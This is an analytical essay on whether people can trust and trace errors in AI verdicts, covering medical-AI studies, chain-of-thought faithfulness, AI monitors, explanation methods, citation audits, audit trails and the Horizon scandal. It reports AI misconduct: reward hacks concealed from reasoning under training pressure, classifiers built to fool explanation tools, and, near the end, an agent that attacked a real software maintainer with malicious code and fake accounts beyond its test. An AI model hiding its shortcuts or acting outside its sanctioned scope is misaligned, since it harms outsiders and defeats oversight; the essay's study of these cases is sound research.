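The professors switched to the AI's answer in 50 of the 76 cases and were right in 48 of those. They rejected it in the other 26 and were right in 11. That gave them 59 right answers, two or three fewer than if they had deferred every time. Their overall accuracy with the AI's help was 89.7%, compared with 95% for the AI alone. Most of the shortfall came from images on which a professor had first agreed with the AI and later chose something else, which Yi and colleagues attribute to ordinary inconsistency. These results are what we would expect from the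 track-record argument when people cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

However, the reference diagnosis was weak. It was based on agreement between two otologists, and the study left out every image on which they disagreed, so the hardest cases were missing. The AI's training labels came from the same kind of agreement. The AI had therefore learned to match the kind of judgement that Yi and colleagues used to score it, which probably inflated its score.

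*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with firmer outcomes. Four consultants in Singapore read mammograms from 500 women, half of whom had cancer. Biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and biopsies or two years of follow-up had ruled out cancer in the other women. The consultants disagreed with the AI in 319 of 2,000 readings, and the figures fit the session in which they could see its risk scores before deciding. The AI was right in only 174 of these disagreements (55%), and the consultants were right in the other 145.

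Knowing which side reported cancer was far more informative. The AI was right in 157 of the 236 cases where only it indicated cancer, and the consultant was right in 66 of the 83 where only the consultant did. Believing whichever side reported cancer would have been right in 223 of the 319 cases, much more often than always following the AI or always following the consultant. This rule can be discovered without examining the network's inner workings, but doing so requires the joint record that Peng and colleagues recommend. The rule would work very badly in ordinary screening, where the German figures show that a cancer reported by only one side is nearly always a false alarm.

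An AI can help experts even when it is less accurate than they are. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial fracture detector on X-rays of children with a rare bone disease that its makers had not specifically trained it for. The AI read 74.8% of the examinations correctly, while seven radiologists averaged 83.4% without its help. At least eight weeks later, the radiologists were shown the AI's output and their accuracy rose to 90.7%. When they changed their minds about an image, they usually moved towards the AI's answer, and 82.8% of those changes were correct, mostly because they withdrew false alarms.

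Preemption gives no reason to consult a source less reliable than oneself. The total-evidence view does, and here the radiologists seem to have known which of the AI's answers to accept. Some of the gain may have come from reading the same X-rays a second time, since no group reread them without AI. The professors of otology had the opposite experience with a better AI. Whether experts should weigh an AI's verdict or adopt it therefore probably depends on how well they can recognise its mistakes.

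The choice of reviewer can also settle a disagreement in advance. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026), an AI's findings differed from the radiologists' reports in 546 of 650 scans. Another radiologist reviewed the differences and sided with the original report in all but two. The AI may have been that poor, but a reviewer with the same training may also share the original radiologists' blind spots. Hospitals that always count the human as right will record every disagreement as an AI error.

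Panels may undervalue machines in a similar way. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on a Swedish trial with 54,991 women, in which radiologists discussed every mammogram that a colleague or an AI had flagged. They called back 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Among the women called back, cancer was found in 3.4% of those flagged by only one radiologist and 22% of those flagged only by the AI. We would expect a higher rate for the AI if the panel accepted only its most convincing alarms. But for every 1,000 mammograms flagged only by the AI, about ten cancers were confirmed, compared with about five for every 1,000 flagged by only one radiologist. Nobody yet knew how many of the women the panel did not call back had cancer.

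## Whether the explanations AI systems give locate their errors

The professors of otology saw only the AI's answers and could not tell which were wrong. An explanation might have helped. Suppose the hospital updates its biopsy system so that the word "malignant" now comes with a paragraph of reasoning, a coloured map of the parts of the slide that most affected the output, and references to two pathology articles. The pathologist still thinks the tissue is benign, and she wants to know where the system went wrong, if it did.

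A written explanation of a diagnosis will help a pathologist locate an error if its steps are the ones that produced the diagnosis and she can find the false one. If the network responded to dark cell nuclei and the explanation describes the shape of the glands, she could refute every sentence and be no closer to the error. A map of what the network relied on has to be accurate, and she has to know from elsewhere whether a sound diagnosis would rely on the same features. Cited articles have to exist, support the sentences that cite them, and be where the system got its claims. She can then check whether a false claim came from an article or arose somewhere between the article and the output.

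Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. When an answer is wrong, a faithful explanation can help someone find the error because it can include the mistakes that led to the answer. If the explanation is unfaithful, its reasoning may contain no mistakes even though the answer is wrong.

### Reasoning that leaves out what drove the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether this reasoning includes what drove the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1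 39%.

A hint of this kind is a hard test because a model can follow it without working anything out. Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when the task was too difficult to do without written steps. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, summarise a similar result from the 2026 benchmark MonitorBench, where reasoning was less informative when an inserted cue mainly affected the final response than when an added condition shaped the intermediate steps.

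Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The same model can look very unfaithful on one test and almost perfectly faithful on another, so no single percentage describes how far its reasoning can be believed.

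A biopsy verdict is probably closer to the hint than to the difficult task, because a network can classify an image without writing anything. A paragraph that accompanies the verdict may therefore have played no part in reaching it.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, hacking-related wording in the reasoning fell by 61%, but features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

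Suppose that the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were mentioned. By the end there were 126, of which about 46 were silent and 80 mentioned. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Most of the 61% drop in suspicious words must therefore have come from something else, perhaps from saying less about each hack. A supervisor who counted those words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half when it had probably increased.

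In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy seems right for anyone who wants to trace errors. But it also means the value of written reasoning depends on how the developer trained the model, which a hospital usually cannot see.

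### Finding the false step

Even if the reasoning is faithful, somebody still has to find the mistake in it. Yeadon and colleagues measured how well AI models do this. They had three leading models write numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning. Nobody had planted the errors. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, two AI models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

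Eight models then acted as monitors. Each had to judge whether a solution contained an error and, if so, name the first false step. They did this first without the correct answer and then with it. The main score, balanced accuracy, averages the share of flawed solutions a monitor flags and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. The monitors averaged 64% without the answer and 80% with it.

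Most of that gain had little to do with reading the reasoning. A rule that ignored the reasoning and flagged every solution with a wrong final answer would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions, or 78%, and pass all 130 sound ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 89%, higher than the average monitor's, even though it would never locate an error. The monitors' results show the same pattern. When they had the correct answer, they flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. They flagged 8 points fewer of the flawed solutions with correct answers, though the margin of error for that drop includes no change.

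The monitors identified the exact false step in 26% of the flawed solutions when they weren't given the answer, and in 38% when they were. The lower figure is more relevant to the oncologist, since nobody can give her a certified diagnosis. It is an average over a mixed group, so the best monitors probably do better. Experts also disagree about where an error is. When the physicists and the debating models both named a step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time, and in a pilot study pairs of annotators agreed on the exact step 43% of the time. They agreed much more often on whether an error existed.

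Yeadon and colleagues also gave seven of the monitors 82 solutions with wrong answers and falsely told them that the answers were certified as correct. The monitors' flagging rate was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 instances, a monitor working without an answer had correctly identified the step containing the error. In 98 of those, it let the same solution pass after the false assurance. The strongest monitors were among the most affected. Claude Fable 5's flagging rate fell from 83% to 19%.

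The researchers also tried the opposite lie, telling the monitors that a wrong answer was correct for each of 50 sound solutions. Flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

If people behave at all like the monitors, a pathologist who is sure that the system's verdict of "malignant" is wrong may find a flaw in a sound sentence of its explanation. She would then seem to have what Christensen asks for, a reason to blame the other party that does not depend on her own diagnosis. But she would have found the flaw because of her diagnosis. She could guard against this by marking the doubtful steps before she sees the verdict, or by having a colleague who has not seen it do so.

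Of the 24 errors in solutions with correct answers, only two broke the argument. Eight were in lines of thought that the model explored and then dropped or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips too small to affect the result. One of the two that broke the argument was in the solution to a question about putting a mute on a violin, which asked in part whether a certain quantity goes up or down. The model correctly answered "down" but argued from the amplitude of a vibration, when the quantity was its frequency. The frequency also falls, because the mute adds mass. A monitor that catches every false sentence would flag 22 harmless errors for every two that broke the argument.

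### Where an error starts and where it shows

A mistake can also be invisible at the step where it occurs. Suppose a model reasoning about a patient with chest pain wrongly attributes the pain to the heart at step 2. Steps 3 to 6 make sense given that assumption. At step 7 the model has to explain away a normal heart scan, and its explanation makes no sense. A reader who stops at the first step that does not follow will blame step 7, although the model made the mistake at step 2.

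*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to correct for this. The method checks whether each step follows from what came before and properly supports what comes next. Where the two checks conflict, it divides the steps more finely and checks again. It then picks out a few suspect steps, rewrites each one, and tests whether the inconsistency disappears. This resembles the "what if" question that Beisbart's super-scientist could not answer from a complete log. But it tests whether the repaired text is consistent, while an engineer needs to know whether the model would have given a different answer.

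On 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, the method located the first error in 68% to 81% of the flawed ones, depending on which model did the checking. An existing method that only reads forwards located it in 68% to 80%. Medical reasoning was harder, but the gain was larger. The new method located the first error in 27% to 42% of the flawed medical solutions, compared with 12% to 34% for the older one. It also raised more false alarms, wrongly rejecting 13% to 51% of the sound medical solutions, compared with 12% to 41%. The researchers had inserted the medical errors themselves, so natural ones might be easier or harder to find.

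Accuracy also fell with length on an arithmetic task that Wang and colleagues could extend, from 98% on the shortest version to 57% on the longest. The forward-reading method's accuracy fell from 99% to 47%.

Some errors never produce a visible contradiction. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, repaired security holes in software. In a "silent failure", the repaired program runs and passes the available tests but still has a security hole. Reviewers confirmed 95 silent failures among 3,684 recorded repairs.

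Bai and colleagues looked for where each error began by comparing successive versions of the code and having an AI judge score the security reasoning at every turn. The judge saw only what had happened up to that turn and had to support each score above zero with a quotation. The researchers then used a fixed rule to identify the earliest turn at which the repair departed from its purpose. In their example, an agent plans to use a mode that encrypts identical blocks of data identically, which leaks patterns, and writes the faulty line two turns later. Comparing versions of the file reveals that line but not the earlier decision that led to it.

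The method assigned an origin in 93 of the 95 cases. It attributed 51 to a security requirement that the agent never addressed, 37 to the choice of an inadequate defence, and only five to the code change itself. The method's rule makes this result likely, so the counts are not strong evidence that planning, rather than coding, is the weak point. If an agent mentions a relevant defence at any point before the faulty code, the rule counts the defence as inadequate because the finished program turned out to be unsafe. An agent that planned well but coded the plan badly would therefore be recorded as having a bad plan. The rule traces an error to the code change only when it cannot trace it to an earlier turn, and all five such cases came from a tool that plans and writes in a single message.

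When the same judge scored the cases three times, it gave the same type of origin in 96% of them and the same turn in 88%. A second judge agreed with the first on the type in 92% of cases and on the turn in 78%. These figures measure only consistency, because two judges can share a mistake, as the hospital's two networks shared 40 errors. No human checked whether the chosen turns were right. Human annotators did check the simpler labels, such as whether the agent had introduced the hole or inherited it, and agreed with the method about 80% to 90% of the time.

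The method also requires that people have already confirmed a failure and identified the hole. It could help a software company improve its process after discovering a hole, but the oncologist could not use it to find out whether the verdict in front of her is wrong.

### Maps of what the model used

Image classifiers often produce no written reasoning, so researchers use methods that explain a model's output after the fact, for example by colouring the pixels that influenced it most. Durán and Jongsma objected that such an explanation may be as doubtful as the system it explains. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) assume that the model is reliable and the explanation faithful, and ask whether the two together justify a claim about how the world works.

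One argument is that a scientist cannot tell from a model's reliability and its explanation's faithfulness whether the explanation describes the real process. Let f be the real process, such as the way a disease changes tissue, h the trained model, and g the explanation. Reliability is how well the outputs of h match the outcomes of f, and faithfulness is how well g matches h. Neither measures whether h works the way f does. Two models can therefore give the same reliable outputs, and both can have faithful explanations, even if only one of them works the way f does. Only that model's explanation would describe the real process.

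Oh and Jin work through three cases, the first of which is real. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and explanation methods showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. The positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, which used different markers. Swapping the markers between images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the networks were using them. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

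In the second case, the misleading feature predicts the disease everywhere. Suppose staff always position sick patients differently from healthy ones, and a network detects the position instead of the disease. It will pass every test on every population, because a network that detects the disease would give the same outputs. A single sick patient in a healthy patient's position would distinguish the two networks, but no such patient appears. Someone has to create the case, by altering an image or by finding a ward where everyone lies the same way, and that takes knowledge of the disease or of hospital practice. In the third case, a model gives the same output as the real process for every possible input but computes it differently.

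The premises that neither comparison involves the internal workings of f and that different mechanisms can give identical outputs both seem correct. The next step is doubtful. Oh and Jin hold that if a scientist would have the same credentials when her belief was false, those credentials can't justify it when it is true. By that standard, very little would justify any belief. The biopsy system, for example, has the same 95% track record whether its output is right or wrong, yet Oh and Jin themselves accept that a good record justifies belief in a model's predictions.

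Reliability can also be indirect evidence of mechanism. Imagine 100 networks that score well on their first test, ten of which detect the disease itself while 90 use some shortcut. Testing at new hospitals eliminates 80 of the 90. Half of the 20 that remain detect the disease, so the chance that a remaining network does so has risen from 10% to 50%. More testing of the same kind will not raise that chance further if the remaining shortcuts work everywhere. Oh and Jin can fairly reply that the figures of ten and 90 did not come from the tests. Their conclusion still holds in a weaker form. Reliability and faithfulness can be evidence about how the world works, but only when combined with other knowledge about it.

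A faithful explanation describes the network rather than the disease, which is a problem for a scientist who wants to learn how the disease works. It is less of a problem for locating errors, because an engineer who wants to know why a network fails needs a claim about the network. In the X-ray case, the explanations helped locate the error. The maps showed what the networks were using, the swaps confirmed it, and anyone who knew that a marker is not a symptom could see what was wrong. The resulting error theory predicted failure at other hospitals.

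The pathologist could likewise dismiss the verdict if a map of the disputed slide highlighted the edge of the glass. She would learn much less from a map that highlighted the cell nuclei, because a correct or a mistaken diagnosis could depend on them. The nuclei might be dark because of cancer, inflammation or the new scanner, and the map would look the same in all three cases.

Real methods are also less faithful than Oh and Jin assume for the sake of argument. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) attacked two popular methods that explain a model by probing it with artificially altered inputs. They built classifiers that sorted real people by race but switched to a harmless rule when they detected altered inputs, so the explanations pointed to harmless features. Explanations can also fail without deliberate deception. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective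 for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on misleading signals. They found that the methods they tested were of little use to someone who did not already suspect the signal, especially if it was hard to see, like a slight blur in the background. A darkened image from a new scanner is a signal of this kind.

### Tracing the computation itself

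Researchers can also follow a model's internal steps instead of asking it for reasons or probing it from outside. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. If the answer had been wrong, checking that description would not have located the mistake, because the model had not used that method.

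Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for errors directly in a model's internal steps. They replaced parts of a small language model with components that are easier to interpret, then graphed which internal features influenced which others during each reasoning step. A classifier trained to judge from these graphs whether a step was correct did better than methods that used only the model's output. In one example, the model multiplied too early in a calculation, but it got the step right after the researchers suppressed an internal feature connected with multiplication.

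This is the closest thing so far to full error tracing, because the researchers found a place inside the network, changed it, and saw the error disappear. But they did it on tasks such as arithmetic and logic, where people can say which steps are correct. The signs of error also differed between kinds of task, so a detector trained on arithmetic might not work on others. Nobody has a list of correct steps for recognising a tumour, so it is unclear what a similar detector for the biopsy system would learn from.

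### Which errors readers miss

An explanation that contains the error doesn't help readers who fail to notice it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one AI judgement each about whether the behaviour in a scene was morally acceptable, with a picture and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning contained no error. In the rest, the researchers removed an important step, inserted a contradiction, or added a detail that was not in the scene. They asked each participant whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the judgement, and whether they would trust the system in similar cases.

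| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average agreement (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Participants were asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, not where it was. Since 15.5% of people reported an error in reasoning that had none, some of those who answered correctly about flawed reasoning were probably reacting to something else. Even so, people noticed missing steps much less often than other errors. This may be because readers can see a contradiction on the page but have to work out that a step is absent. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common fault in reasoning that six AI models had produced without interference.

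People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error in the reasoning. Among those who saw flawed reasoning, agreement averaged 4.08 for people who missed the error and 3.30 for people who reported one. Park and colleagues say their results don't show that agreement causes inattention. Participants answered the question about errors first, and finding an error is a good reason to agree less.

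The effect of tone is better established, because the researchers assigned it at random. Participants reported an error in 47% of cases when the wording was neutral and in 41% when it included phrases like "without doubt". The difference was greatest for missing steps. The confident wording did not make people agree more or trust the system more.

Missing steps were also the hardest errors for AI models to detect, but detection depended heavily on how the request was worded. When asked generally to look for errors, a model found 31% of the missing steps. When given a list of the kinds of error to look for, it found 79% without raising more false alarms. When asked to look only for missing steps, it found 90%, but it also wrongly flagged half of the clean reasoning.

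If the same is true of doctors, an error theory makes explanations more useful. A pathologist who knows that the system misreads inflamed tissue can check whether its explanation considers inflammation. Without that knowledge, she would find nothing in a fluent paragraph about glands and nuclei to prompt the question. However, the moral scenes in this experiment had no agreed answers and the participants were not experts, so the rates for doctors could be quite different.

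### Whether cited pages support the claims

Citations seem the easiest of the three to check, because anyone can open the page. Other people discovered the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* when they tried to find them. A citation to a real page that does not support the claim is harder to catch, because the reader has to read the page.

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) is a large audit of whether the sources that several language models cite support their answers to medical questions. Wu and colleagues split the answers into single statements and checked each one against the sources cited for it. An AI model did most of the checking, and its verdicts matched the consensus of a group of doctors 88% of the time. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o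 with web search was among the better ones, but about 30% of its statements lacked support. These systems are from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

An unsupported statement may still be true, because a model may have learned the fact in training and attached a page that does not mention it. The audit therefore measures how often a reader could trace a claim to its source, and gives little evidence of how often the claims were wrong. Checking the source still helps the pathologist, because if the cited article does not contain the claim, she knows to look for the error in the system and not in the medical literature.

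A citation may also mislead the pathologist when the cited page does support the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al.) distinguishes a citation that supports a statement from one that the model used to produce it. A model can generate a statement from what it learned in training and then attach a retrieved document that agrees. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of the citations were of this kind. Suppose the pathologist finds that the system cites an outdated article for its claim about nuclei, and the hospital removes the article from the system's library. If the system had only attached the article afterwards, it will keep making the same claim and cite something else.

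## What audit trails record and what they leave out

The hospital can test whether the outdated article had any influence by removing it, running the same slide again and seeing whether the claim about nuclei changes. The test works only if everything else stays as it was, so somebody must have stored all that went into the first run. For the biopsy system, a complete audit trail would hold at least this:

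| Record | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| Input | A second scan of the same glass slide would give a slightly different image |
| Model version | The developer may have replaced the network since |
| Settings | These include the score at which the system says "malignant", its written instructions, and the random numbers it used to choose words |
| Retrieved material | Publishers correct and withdraw articles |
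| Tool calls | Another program, such as a cell counter, may have returned a wrong number |
| Human edits | A technician may have cropped the image, or a doctor may have changed the report |

When an AI agent works for hours, the record of its work may grow too long for the model to take in. The model then writes a summary, which becomes part of its input as it continues. Any mistake in the summary can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

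With all of this an engineer could probably reproduce the mistaken verdict of "malignant", but to learn why it happened she has to change something and run the system again. If the trail holds 20 items that she could each swap for an alternative, she can try them one at a time in 20 runs, but that will miss some causes. For example, if the new scanner and an unusual stain were each enough to produce "malignant", changing only one of them would not change the verdict. Trying every pair takes another 190 runs, and trying every combination takes more than a million.

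The audit trail also records only what passed through the system. It does not show that someone mislabelled the training images years earlier, or that the tissue was benign.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In Britain, hundreds of people faced court cases based on data from Horizon, an accounting system whose records they could not see. The Post Office installed Horizon in its branches from 1999, and a company that later became part of Fujitsu built it. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches. When Horizon showed more cash than a branch held, the Post Office usually demanded that the sub-postmaster pay the difference, and it often prosecuted for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office brought about 700 of those cases.

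English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this requirement had become impractical and recommended repealing it. It relied partly on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from data entry mistakes. That view was wrong about Horizon, the accounting system the Post Office was still installing when the repeal took effect.

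The presumption worked against Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington. Horizon showed shortfalls of about £25,000 over a few months in 2004. He rang the helplines repeatedly, but nobody found a cause. When the Post Office sued, he represented himself and argued that the money had never been missing. The judge saw no evidence of a fault and concluded in 2007 that Horizon had been working properly in all material respects. Castleton had to pay the shortfall and about £321,000 in legal costs, which bankrupted him.

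Castleton offered a rebutting defeater, but the court wanted an undercutting one, meaning evidence that Horizon was a poor guide to the cash in his branch. Fujitsu held most of that evidence in its detailed transaction records, its support staff's incident tickets, and a Known Error Log of faults and how to handle them. Sub-postmasters could print reports in the branch, but these rarely helped them find the cause of a shortfall.

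The presumption resembles an argument from a track record, because Horizon handled an enormous number of transactions and got most of them right. Suppose that 12,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts a year, and that a software fault creates a large false shortfall in one account in 10,000. Then 99.99% of accounts are free of such faults, yet Horizon still creates about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes large shortfalls at the same rate, and nothing else causes them, half of the people the Post Office accuses are innocent.

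### How the court found the bugs

Eventually 555 claimants sued the Post Office together, and the trial about Horizon itself depended on records that Castleton never had. The Post Office at first resisted handing over the Known Error Log. Once the claimants' computing expert, Jason Coyne, had the log and the incident tickets, he could match reports from branches to faults that Fujitsu's engineers had diagnosed. The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, relied partly on statistics. He estimated how often bugs could have affected accounts across all branches and concluded that they could explain only a tiny part of the claimants' losses. The judge, Peter Fraser, rejected this. One weakness of such an estimate is that the claimants had come forward because something was wrong with their accounts, so they were not a random sample of branches.

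The Post Office had acknowledged three bugs before the trial. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), the High Court found many more, and an appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists them with the years in which they occurred. The first bug listed is a mismatch between receipts and payments. It could make a branch's books appear to balance when they did not, so that the branch and the Post Office had different figures. Notes of a 2010 meeting about it record a warning that news of the bug could damage confidence in Horizon and affect legal cases then under way.

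Another bug is named after Dalmellington in Scotland. A sub-postmistress was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a small outreach branch when the screen failed to clear. She pressed the key again, and Horizon entered the transfer four times, which put the accounts out by £24,000. A perfect transaction log would contain four transfers, because the software recorded four, so checking the accounts against it alone would reveal no error. To find the fault, an investigator had to know how much cash had really moved, or that the screen sometimes failed to clear.

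The log could also be wrong about who did something. Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, and in the older version of Horizon these could appear to be the branch's own. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible. An audit trail therefore has to record the actions of the people who maintain it, in a form they cannot change.

Fraser found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not robust, and that its successor still had many bugs. The *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019) counts one positive finding for the Post Office, that the version then running was "relatively robust". We can infer little from that about the earlier version that bankrupted Castleton.

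The judgment identified faults in the software but did not decide which fault, if any, had caused each claimant's shortfall. The parties settled before a trial could decide that. The Court of Appeal still quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Neither had to trace the error in each account, because the convictions depended on Horizon's data and nobody could safely rely on it. In this case, finding faults in the software helped people even though their own shortfalls had not been traced to a particular fault.

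Reform of the presumption has been slow. The Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence between January and April 2025 on how criminal courts should treat software-generated evidence. It proposed to exclude routine material, such as breathalyser readings and digital photographs. The presumption still applied at the end of 2025. Returning to the old rule might not help much, because someone who knows nothing about a computer's bugs can certify that it is working properly. A duty to disclose error logs to the other side would have helped Castleton more.

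### Reliability tests in American courts

American federal courts put the burden on the party that relies on an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, that party must show that four things are more likely than not:

- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

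A track record bears mainly on the third condition. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court said a judge may consider a method's known or potential error rate, along with whether it has been tested and peer reviewed, what standards control its use, and whether experts in the field accept it. These factors resemble Durán's reliability indicators, and they don't require anyone to follow the method step by step. The fourth condition is closer to what critics of opaque sources want. A method that is right 95% of the time can still go wrong on a slide from a badly adjusted scanner, and a lawyer can ask a pathologist how she dealt with that problem.

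If a party offers an AI system's output without an expert witness, the opposing lawyer cannot cross-examine the system, and Rule 702 does not clearly apply. The party may need only to satisfy a looser rule on authenticity, by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result. The judiciary's advisory committee on evidence proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would require machine-generated evidence to meet Rule 702's four conditions for expert testimony if the evidence would fall under that rule when given by a witness. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

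In its draft note, the committee asks judges to consider whether the process has been validated in circumstances similar enough to the case at hand. Judges would therefore face the problem of choosing a range of cases, and the draft gives no rule for how similar the circumstances must be. It also does not require the machine's owner to hand over logs, so a defendant who suspects a fault would have to obtain them through the ordinary rules on disclosure, much as the sub-postmasters did.

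Rule 707 is a proposal that the judiciary published in August 2025 and opened to public comment until 16 February 2026. To become law, it also needs approval from further judicial bodies and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it. On that timetable, it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

### Logs and explanations under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems work. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. The duty is general for other high-risk systems, and a developer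 might meet it with a log that has too little detail for anyone to rerun an output.

Developers and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. That is long enough to investigate a rejected loan application, but perhaps not a misread biopsy. A hospital that learned after two years that a "benign" result was wrong might already have deleted the record an investigator needed.

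Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that a person considers harmful, she can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A bank could answer that it refused a loan because of a low credit score, and would not have to explain why the score was low. The right covers only listed uses, including hiring, credit and policing. Diagnostic software normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list, so the patient with the disputed biopsy would probably have no claim.

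An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Replaying an incident

Some investigators already have far better records than these laws require. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well AI agents with internet access could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security staff noticed unusual data transfers and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press him to accept it. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An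 alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The transcript contained the model's actions and its written reasoning, in which it called the people it was attacking "personas". An obvious explanation was that the model had mistaken real people for characters in the exercise. If so, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident. They took the summary the model would have worked from just before a key step, replaced its misleading descriptions with neutral ones, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was real and had no part in the exercise. The model then resumed its task while another program simulated the outside world's responses so that nobody could be harmed. In separate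 runs, they stopped the model and asked it whether the attack would hurt a real person and whether it was within the rules.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16 additions, it still attacked, or prepared to attack, in all 25 runs. If its true chance of stopping in any given run had been above about 11%, this result would have occurred less than 5% of the time. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

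This is strong evidence against the simple explanation, at least for the replayed runs. Information that should have corrected the mistake made no visible difference, but an explicit prohibition made a large one. Nobody could have learned that from even a complete transcript. The result is weaker evidence that the model "knew" it was doing harm while it attacked, because its answers came from separate runs, and the earlier doubts about whether written reasoning is faithful apply here too. The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, three models still showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

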